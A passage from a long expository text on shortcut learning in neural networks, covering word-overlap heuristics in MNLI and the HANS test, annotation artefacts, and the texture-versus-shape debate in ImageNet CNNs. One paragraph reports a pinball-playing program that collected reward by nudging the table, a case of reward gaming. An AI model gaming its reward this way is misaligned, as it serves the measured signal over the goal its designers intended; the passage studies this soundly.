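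By this standard, the number of pictures in a dataset can be misleading. Beery and colleagues trained their network on 13,553 pictures from only ten places. Zech and colleagues had over 150,000 scans, but from only two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the NIH. For judging how a rule will do at new cameras or new hospitals, the sample sizes are therefore ten places and two hospital systems.

The experiments with pasted backgrounds lack the representative design that Brunswik called for, because putting a fish on a background from a picture of a dog breaks a connection that holds in life. Such pictures are a good way to test whether a network uses the background, but a poor guide to how often using it will lead to mistakes, since people rarely photograph fish in living rooms.

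The word "environment" suggests a place where a creature lives and meets things about as often as they occur there. Camera-trap data come fairly close to this, because the dataset keeps the uneven mixture of species that each camera recorded, including blurred and badly lit pictures. Collections of photographs from the web are further from it. As Beery and colleagues point out, photographers prefer well-lit scenes with the subject in the middle, and the makers of datasets often balance the classes, which are not balanced in nature. A set that joins COVID-19 cases from one source to healthy patients from another doesn't resemble any real place, because no hospital has had one style of lettering on the X-rays of all its sick patients and another on those of all its healthy ones.

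How people assemble a dataset affects which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one possible shortcut, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If a detector can separate the positive from the negative cases in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Some datasets are therefore much more like a clinic than others, although a dataset without these two shortcuts may contain different ones.

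A defender of shortcuts can reply that none of this matters, because the dataset, however strange, was all the network ever encountered, and a rule can only adapt to the conditions under which it developed. The ecological view of human biases is similar. As Fabi and Hagendorff summarise it, biases become flaws when people's current environment no longer matches the one they adapted to, or in artificial laboratory settings.

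The reply is strongest for worst-case confounding, where, as with the stars and moons, the training labels do not show which of two tasks the designers meant. It is weaker for the horse tags, because four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. The collection itself therefore gave any learner good reason to attend to the horses, which the Fisher-vector classifier partly did.

Networks have also often been trained on more than one dataset. The deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested had trained on other pictures before it was trained on PASCAL, which may be why it ignored the tag. The camera-trap network and the pneumonia networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. For networks like these, anyone defending shortcut learning as ecologically rational has to explain why only the last dataset counts as the environment.

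Even where the reply succeeds, it explains how the network learned its rule but leaves open whose goal the rule should serve. Lapuschkin and colleagues discuss this for a program that learned to win at video pinball by nudging the table. They write that, from the program's point of view, this is a clever way to collect reward and not cheating. The same reasoning fits Hans, who got carrots for correct answers. It is harder to apply to a pneumonia network, because after training nobody computes its loss and it gains nothing from a correct answer. Doctors use its output, and their goal is to find the patients who are ill.

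## Measuring how good the cue is: word overlap in sentence inference

Once somebody has named an environment, the next step is to measure how good the cue is there. This is hard with photographs, where someone must first decide what counts as grass, but easier with text. One of the best-documented shortcuts in language processing depends only on which words two sentences share, so anyone with the training data can count how often it works.

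In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). "I live in Carrollton" leaves "I have a house in Carrollton" open, since the speaker may live in a flat. The usual training set is MNLI, which has 392,702 pairs from several genres. For each premise, a crowd worker (someone who does small paid jobs online) wrote one hypothesis of each kind. About a third of the pairs are therefore entailments, so a system that always answers "entailment" is right about a third of the time.

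### Three rules that ignore meaning

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on MNLI would adopt three simple rules:

- The lexical overlap rule answers "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.
- The subsequence rule answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.
- The constituent rule answers "entailment" if that run is also a complete unit in the grammar of the premise, such as a clause.

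| Rule | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The judge called the lawyer. → The lawyer called the judge. |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

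Every pair that fits the constituent rule also fits the subsequence rule, and every pair that fits the subsequence rule also fits the lexical overlap rule. Each rule has the form of a one-cue heuristic, which yields a verdict only when its cue is present.

### Validity

McCoy and colleagues counted how many pairs in the MNLI training set support each rule and how many contradict it. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

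| Rule | Supporting | Contradicting | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 0.89 | 0.62% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 0.95 | 0.34% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 0.95 | 0.27% |

For lexical overlap, the calculation is 2,158 / (2,158 + 261) = 0.89. Only a third of all pairs are entailed, so full overlap raises the chance of entailment from about 0.33 to 0.89. This is a very good cue by the standards of the German cities, slightly better than having a football team in the top league.

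Part of the broad rule's validity comes from the cases covered by the narrower ones. Removing the subsequence cases leaves 884 supporting and 189 contradicting pairs, in which the shared words come in a new order or with gaps between them. For these pairs, overlap has a validity of 0.82.

In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a network could handle these with a second rule, which answers "contradiction" when only the premise has a negation, and keep the overlap rule for everything else. A learner that checked for negation first and overlap second would be doing something close to take-the-best. Without those 133 pairs, the validity of overlap rises to 2,158 / (2,158 + 128), or 0.94, provided that few of the supporting pairs have a negation only in the premise.

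These figures are less exact than they look. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, counted 727 MNLI pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. That is almost three times McCoy's figure for what seems to be the same kind of pair. Different handling of punctuation, capitals and repeated words could explain some of the gap. With 727 exceptions and the original 2,158 supporting pairs, the cue's validity would be 0.75, but a looser match would add supporting pairs too, so the validity might not fall much.

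The cue is also good in SNLI, an older dataset whose premises are photo captions. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. With three classes of equal size, this gives a validity of 8.8 / (8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or about 0.96, and a coverage of about 3%. The cue is several times more common in SNLI than in MNLI, even though crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for both under nearly the same instructions.

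### Coverage

Coverage is where the cue does badly. Only 2,419 of the 392,702 training pairs have full overlap, so the lexical overlap rule gives a verdict in about six cases out of a thousand. With three possible answers, someone who used the rule alone and guessed otherwise would be right in a share of cases equal to

coverage × validity + (1 − coverage) / 3 = 0.0062 × 0.89 + 0.9938 / 3 ≈ 0.337.

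Guessing alone gives 0.333. Full overlap resembles the national capital cue among the German cities, which is highly reliable but almost never applies.

The low coverage also means that a network loses almost no accuracy by following the rule blindly. If it answered "entailment" for every fully overlapping pair in the training set, it would make 261 mistakes, or 0.07% of all training pairs. The same rate would give six or seven mistakes on MNLI's development set, the 9,815 pairs that researchers commonly use as a test.

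Full overlap is so rare that it is puzzling for a network to learn a rule from it. The network may instead learn something broader from partial overlap, which is far more common, and its behaviour at full overlap may be the extreme case. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) provides the numbers to compare the two cues. Its software has a language model propose surface patterns and then measures how each pattern relates to the labels, here on a balanced sample of 5,000 MNLI pairs. In one pattern, the shared words make up more than half of the shorter sentence. Of the pairs with this pattern, 54% are entailed, and 38.7% of all entailed pairs have it. Ravuru and Srivastava call the second figure coverage, but it refers to entailed pairs only. Since a third of the pairs are entailed, the share of all pairs with the pattern is 0.387 / 3 / 0.54, or about 0.24.

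Partial overlap is a much weaker cue than full overlap but applies about 40 times as often. Using only partial overlap, and guessing where it doesn't apply, gives about 38% correct answers, which is five points above chance. Doing the same with full overlap gains only a third of a point. A network trained to lower its average loss can therefore gain much more from the weaker cue.

### Traces of the crowd workers

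These cues are good partly because of how paid workers write hypotheses. A quick way to write an entailed sentence is to delete words from the premise, and Gururangan and colleagues suggest that many workers did this. Regularities that come from the habits of the people who write or label the data are called annotation artefacts.

Gururangan and colleagues measured how much such habits reveal by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The intended task is to judge the relation between two sentences, so it can't be done from only one of them. Yet the classifier was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for that baseline.

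The individual cues are easy to understand. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral, they added a purpose or a cause that the premise left open. For contradiction, they often used a negation or described somebody as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. SNLI's instructions may have suggested some of these choices, since the example answers for a picture of two dogs running in a field included "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick". Length is also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral.

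About a fifth of the pairs in Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI sample have a negation in the hypothesis, and 53% of those pairs are contradictions. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the top signs of contradiction for a model that reads only SNLI's hypotheses.

Sentences written by language models also contain artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) tested classifiers that read only the hypotheses in data written by three language models, and also found high accuracy. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on another model's than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share writing patterns that differ from those of crowd workers. The writers, human or artificial, are therefore part of the environment,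 and a cue's validity can change when the writers change.

Such cues can be present in the data without full systems relying on them heavily. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three systems that read both sentences and divided the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best system was right on 87.6% of the easy pairs in MNLI's first test set and 64.1% of the hard ones. This gap fits their view that the systems rely on artefacts. But 64.1% is far above the third expected from guessing, so the best system also learned a good deal from comparing the sentences. And anyone who sensibly uses the hypothesis's wording when unsure will do worse on pairs chosen because that wording misleads.

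A good reader shouldn't ignore these cues either. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two properties of a feature. Its probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, and its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a system that judges reviews should ignore it. Negation and word overlap have high necessity and low sufficiency, so a system should use them but not rely on either alone. For example, nobody can tell whether a sentence contradicts the premise without knowing whether it contains "not", but the presence of "not" isn't enough to tell.

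### The HANS test

To find out whether networks rely on overlap alone, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, which shares its name with Pfungst's horse. Like Pfungst's use of questioners who did not know the answer, it separates the cue from the right response. For each of the three rules, they wrote five templates in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. One template of the second kind is "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", followed by a hypothesis in which the second noun does the action. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all.

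They chose the vocabulary so that every noun made sense in every position, so a system could not reject a hypothesis merely because it was absurd. They used verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI in the required constructions. They also excluded from each rule's pairs any that fit a narrower rule, so in the overlap pairs the hypothesis is never a subsequence of the premise. They merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into "not entailed", so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

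They tested four networks trained on MNLI. Three had learned only from MNLI: one ignored word order, one processed the words in sequence and one combined them according to a grammatical tree. The fourth was BERT, a language model from Google that had learned to fill in missing words in a large body of text before its training on MNLI. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test.

All four models were nearly perfect where the rules hold, but where they fail, most scores were below 10%, far worse than guessing. BERT did best on some kinds of pair. It was right on 39% of the conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It was also right in about half of the cases testing whether a clause after "if" or "unless" has to be true. But when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in the pair about the judge and the lawyer, BERT was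 right in 0% of cases. Earlier work had found that this version of BERT could track subjects and objects well, so it probably had the information it needed but had not learned from MNLI to apply it.

Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the test with three newly trained BERTs. On pairs where the rules fail, the average scores were 9.5% for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequences and 5.3% for constituents. The original result was therefore not peculiar to one training run. Later models with more pretraining do considerably better.

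Like the pictures with pasted backgrounds, HANS is a poor guide to how often a network will be wrong in use. Its designers gave full overlap a coverage of 1.00 and a validity of 0.5. In MNLI, full overlap has a coverage of 0.006 and a validity of 0.89.

Overlap may not explain all of the failures either. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. BERT correctly classified 12.9% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS but 82.5% of those from MNLI. They attribute this gap partly to HANS requiring grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice and adverbs like "probably". *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) also describes HANS as far outside the training data, because its sentences are shorter and share nearly all their words. However,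 many of the MNLI pairs in Joshi's comparison overlap only partially, and a new word in the hypothesis may be enough to reveal that it doesn't follow.

### A rare cue or a common one

In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI pairs. To cover the range between no overlap and full overlap, they sorted the pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.

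| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | Correct when entailed | Correct when not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% |
| 60 to 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| 40 to 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
| 20 to 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| Above 0 but below 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% |

As overlap falls, BERT answers "entailment" steadily less often, and below 20% overlap it misses almost half of the entailed pairs. This looks like a graded use of partial overlap. But accuracy on non-entailed pairs drops abruptly from 83.0% to 13.3% when overlap becomes complete. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the familiar bias towards entailment exists only at full overlap. A simpler explanation for the drop could be that at 90% overlap one new word, such as "women" where the premise has "men", is often enough to determine the answer, whereas at full overlap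 the model can rely only on how the words are arranged. Mislabelled pairs may also contribute, since Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI has some, especially in its unusual groups.

Their second experiment is more informative about where the rule comes from. Before any training on the task, BERT scored nearly the same on HANS pairs where the rules hold (57.5% correct) as on pairs where they fail (53.1%). They then trained it on small random samples of MNLI. With a sample size of 32, the scores were 98.3% and 3.3%. At a coverage of 0.62%, a sample of 32 pairs contains 0.2 fully overlapping pairs on average, and even 32 pairs of each label would contain only 0.6, so BERT can hardly have learned the rule from examples of full overlap. It must have generalised from something more common. Partial overlap is the obvious candidate, though HANS pairs are also short and simple, which could explain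 some of the effect.

Even so, rare pairs can change what a network does. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailed pairs with the most overlap from MNLI, a small fraction of the data, the accuracy of most pretrained models on HANS fell to near chance. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. Adding pairs can also change the result. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) describes adding 101, 405 or 1,215 pairs with subject and object swapped to MNLI. With 405 extra pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, accuracy on one kind of non-entailed subsequence ("The managers heard the secretary resigned", which does not entail that they heard the secretary) rose from 2% to 47%. But accuracy on one kind of entailed subsequence fell from 100% to 75%, apparently because the network had become less likely to answer "entailment" in general.

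So the rule most likely starts as an extension of partial overlap and persists because the training data contain only a few hundred exceptions, too few to correct it. The validity of full overlap probably matters mostly through those exceptions.

McCoy and colleagues also tried a much larger correction. They added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI, and retrained all four networks. The networks then did very well on HANS, except that the one without word order still failed where order matters. BERT's score on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%, and some of what it learned carried over to kinds of sentence that the additions left out. But when the researchers added only passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses, BERT got 0% on passives that did, probably because it had picked up a new shortcut from the researchers' templates.

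### The same data, different rules

If networks adopt overlap rules because the rules fit MNLI, networks trained on MNLI in the same way should adopt the same rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by training BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

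On MNLI's development set the 100 networks were nearly interchangeable. Their scores ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, they ranged from 5% to 55%. The differences within that category were larger still:

| Pairs where lexical overlap misleads | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
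| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw…") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause ("…the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction ("…the presidents and the tourists") | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

One network therefore misclassified every pair like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not entail the second, while another classified two thirds of them correctly. Their MNLI scores were no basis for choosing between them.

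The development set contains too few misleading pairs for its scores to measure how well a network handles them. There are about six or seven, so a network that got them all right would score less than 0.1 percentage points higher than one that got them all wrong, and scores differ by up to 1.2 points for other reasons. Longer training can also improve accuracy on HANS without much change on MNLI. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

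MNLI does constrain the outcome to some extent, since scores on the other five categories of HANS were fairly consistent. All 100 networks did well where the rules hold, and none got more than 14% right where the subsequence rule fails. This is roughly what one would expect from the training data, in which overlap without a subsequence has a validity of 0.82 and 189 exceptions, while the subsequence rule has a validity of 0.95 and only 72 exceptions. Scores varied most across networks where the data contained the most evidence against the rule, though not enough to determine what every network learned. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the passives, on which every network failed.

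McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end at many different solutions with equally low loss, and that which one a network reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. They found that the networks that did well on the overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. If so, training is unlikely to move a network from one basin to the other, because solutions in the other basin fit the training data no better.

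The architecture also matters. The original HANS study tested four networks on sentences such as "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author," which does not entail that the athletes saw the author. The network that used a grammatical tree was correct on 20% of these sentences. BERT was correct on 1%, despite scoring 17 points higher on MNLI.

The evidence is consistent with all 100 networks being ecologically rational in MNLI, since several rules may fit an environment equally well. But defending shortcuts this way weakens the claim considerably. If a network that relies on overlap and one that relies on it much less are equally well adapted, then fit to the environment explains at most why training did not remove the rule, not why a particular network relies on it.

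## Finding out which cue the network uses: texture and shape

After measuring a cue, one has to find out whether the network uses it. The best-known claim about cue use in computer vision is that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, such as a cat's fur, and much less by shape, such as the cat's outline. Many researchers accepted this claim after a careful experiment in 2018, but it is now disputed because other tests of the same networks give different results.

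### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) began by testing people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on silhouettes and line drawings, which keep an object's shape but lose its texture. The networks did much worse than the people. This may be because they depended on texture, or only because their training images included no drawings.

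The researchers therefore set the two cues against each other in more natural-looking pictures. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another, to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 textures. One of the 1,280 results has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. All four networks in the study had correctly classified every source picture, so each could recognise both cues separately. People and networks then chose among 16 categories. If S is the number of pictures they classified by shape and T the number they classified by texture,

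shape bias = S / (S + T).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks' figures were 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues also repainted all of ImageNet, giving each picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, and they concluded that training on the ordinary ImageNet pictures had caused its preference for texture. They ask, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" They call texture a possible shortcut, but someone could use the same question to argue that relying on a sufficient cue is rational.

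### How far small patches go

Whether textures are sufficient is a question about the cue's validity. Brendel and Bethge (2019) come close to answering it in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They altered a ResNet-50 so that it could use only small squares of the picture. Their network, called a BagNet, calculates how strongly each square supports each of the 1,000 classes and averages the results. The average does not depend on where the squares lie, so the network cannot distinguish a wheel under a car from one above it.

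A BagNet using squares of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the picture's area, had the right class among its five best guesses for 87.6% of pictures. Random guessing would achieve 0.5%. A version using squares of 17 by 17 pixels reached 80.5%, as good as AlexNet. In a direct comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and the 33-pixel BagNet 86.4%, so a classifier that ignores all larger structure loses only 6.5 points on ImageNet. Local cues therefore predict ImageNet classes well, though some do so for odd reasons. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it up.

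These figures show what a network could do with local cues, but not whether ordinary networks rely on them. Brendel and Bethge also offer some evidence about ordinary networks. They scrambled pictures with an algorithm that preserves local patterns but destroys the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the task much harder. However, the algorithm works by matching statistics of a network's internal activity, so it may preserve exactly what such a network needs. The algorithm also doesn't work for ResNets.

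Local cues lose most of their value on the repainted pictures. A BagNet with 9-pixel squares scored 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet but 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted version. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures scored 79.0% on them. It scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, ten points below a ResNet-50 trained on those photographs, which scored only 16.4% on the repainted pictures. Each ResNet-50 therefore did better than the other in the environment it was trained in, but the rule learned from the repainted pictures transferred far better.

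### Cropping and blurring

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of texture bias in the training procedure. Engineers usually train networks on random crops of photographs, some as small as 8% of the picture, to add variety. A crop from a cat's flank contains fur but no outline, so cropping makes shape a less dependable cue than in the original photographs. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%.

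They then returned to random crops and altered the pictures in other ways, adding one change after another:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Classified by shape | Classified by texture | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| With distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Also with blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
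| Also with crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Also with more frequent changes and longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Distorting the colours increased shape bias without reducing accuracy. The later steps did reduce it, and the network with the strongest shape bias was 5.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than the standard one. One would expect roughly this if texture is a valuable cue on ImageNet, although heavy distortion may also make training harder for other reasons.

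The crops make it harder to define the network's environment, which complicates the ecological reading. The photographs in ImageNet stayed the same, but the network was trained only on versions processed by its engineers' software. Cropping is a routine processing step, yet it changed which cues were worth using, as did the padding around Lapuschkin's aeroplanes.

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether the networks held any information about shape. They fitted a simple classifier to the internal activity of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, using the conflict pictures. From the last convolutional layer, the classifier identified the shape in 77.9% of cases and the texture in 65.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The network therefore carried plenty of information about shape that had little influence on its answers, so finding a cue inside a network does not prove that the network uses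 it.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that conflict pictures cannot show which cues a network depends on. A network may follow texture when the cues disagree because texture is more conspicuous, yet still need shape to recognise an ordinary photograph. They also raise three objections to the design of the original pictures and experiment.

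Their first objection is that the textures also carried colour and pieces of shape into the conflict pictures. For manufactured objects such as bottles, Geirhos and colleagues had used photographs of many copies side by side, so the "texture" included the objects' outlines.

The second objection is that style transfer puts texture on the background as well as the object. This gives texture an advantage, because a convolutional network adds up evidence from the whole picture. A control experiment in the original paper supports the objection. The networks' texture bias was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white.

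The third concerns the human participants, who answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category. Someone unsure what to look for might have matched the outline in the image to the outline on an icon. Geirhos and colleagues asked one group to ignore shape and click on the texture, and found that these people still often chose the shape. But that group used the same icons, so the control does not rule out outline matching.

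Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

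| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent convolutional network. CLIP learned by matching pictures with captions, and the version here uses a vision transformer, an architecture that can directly relate distant parts of a picture. By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. Newer training removed much of that dependence without changing the architecture, and CLIP came close to the human figures throughout.

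These numbers are less of a reversal than the paper's title suggests. A 6-by-6 grid divides a picture 224 pixels wide into tiles about 37 pixels wide. Only about 2% of the possible positions for a 33-pixel window then lie entirely within one tile, and the rest cross a seam between shuffled pieces. With the 3-by-3 grid, about 43% of the positions lie within one tile. A network that used nothing larger than a BagNet's squares would therefore also cope much better with the coarse grid than with the fine one. The results agree with Brendel and Bethge's main point that networks depend heavily on small regions. Much of the disagreement is over whether to call an eye or a patch of bottle necks a texture or a local shape.

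The scoring rule also affected the figures, but not the order of the cues. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the correct category a probability above one half. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the ResNet-50's figure for disrupted local shape rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, almost the human level.

### How much did each treatment remove?

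How far accuracy drops depends on both how much a network relies on a cue and how much of that cue the experimenters removed. Burgert and colleagues measured how much they had removed with standard image statistics. With settings close to those of the main experiment, the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, so the heading "without texture" would be misleading.

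Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features, which do not depend on the networks under test. From these they calculated J, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them, and expressed the damage done by a treatment as

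damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures).

Jiang and colleagues then compared blurring, which reduces texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring. The researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape after all.

The correction is sound in principle because it involves measuring the cue before judging how much the network relies on it. But Jiang and colleagues also changed the treatments, replacing shuffling with warping and the edge-preserving filter with a plain blur. In Burgert's tests, the plain blur kept only 66% of the shape, against 80% for the other filter, so some of the loss from blurring may be a loss of shape. The features Jiang and colleagues use are also tied to positions in the picture, so warping could count as damage when it has only moved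 things. That would make the networks look less dependent on shape than they are.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the conflict pictures and found that many were hard to read. When people were asked to name the texture, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shape.

They also object to the score. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. In Hermann's table, the network gained 8.4 points on shape between the first row and the third but lost 12.9 on texture, so much of its rise in shape bias came from getting worse at textures. Finally, the usual procedure considers only the 16 categories in the test. A network whose top choice among all 1,000 classes is "rabbit" may be scored as answering "cat"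 because "cat" ranked highest among the 16.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 pictures, each showing one cue in as pure a form as possible. Half of the 20 classes are recognisable by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as brain coral. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the right class in the network's full list of guesses, so a right class ranked second scores 1/2. Texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of both scores. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the old one.

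The choice of classes helps to produce this apparent lack of preference. Kim and colleagues picked classes for which one cue is highly distinctive and made both cues about equally easy to recognise. This makes comparisons between networks fairer, but it leaves out how often each cue is informative in ordinary ImageNet pictures, which we need to know to judge whether a network's cue use fits its environment.

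### What survives

No critic disputes the original counts. On conflict pictures, networks with standard ImageNet training follow texture far more often than people do, and Hermann's figure of 19.5% for ResNet-50 is close to the original 22.1%. The finding that the networks depend on small regions has also held up under quite different tests. The evidence no longer supports the inference that they recognise ordinary photographs mainly by surface texture. They may do so, but the result depends on how the images are treated and how texture is defined. Texture bias is also not a fixed trait of convolutional networks. Burgert and colleagues present this as a correction, but Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to the training data.

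Training on repainted pictures seems to teach networks to disregard texture without making them much better at recognising whole shapes. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures from the same 16 tiles, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it recognises both, so it has to use the arrangement. BagNets performed at chance. Training on repainted pictures had little or no effect on this score, although it greatly increased a network's shape bias.

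The anagrams also reveal differences between networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. A vision transformer trained on labelled pictures scored 76.35% on ImageNet and recognised both pictures in 23.61% of the anagram pairs. Another, trained with text, scored 74.96% on ImageNet but recognised both pictures in 77.78% of pairs. As with the hundred BERTs, networks with nearly equal benchmark scores used very different methods, though here the two networks had also learned from different data.

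Evidence from unaltered photographs would avoid many of these difficulties. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) recorded which textures a network associates with each class, then compared its accuracy on pictures with and without their class's usual texture. Accuracy differed by up to 66%. They also found that over 90% of the confidently misclassified photographs they studied had a texture unusual for their class.

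The method identifies the texture in a photograph from the network's own output. If a network mistakes a photograph for a honeycomb, its output resembles the one it gives for honeycomb-like textures, so the method will tend to assign such a texture to the photograph. Errors would then be associated with unusual textures even if texture had not caused them. People agreed with the method's choice of texture in 61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so its choices do partly reflect the textures people see. But the 66% and the 90% probably overestimate the effect of texture.

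### Different fields, different cues

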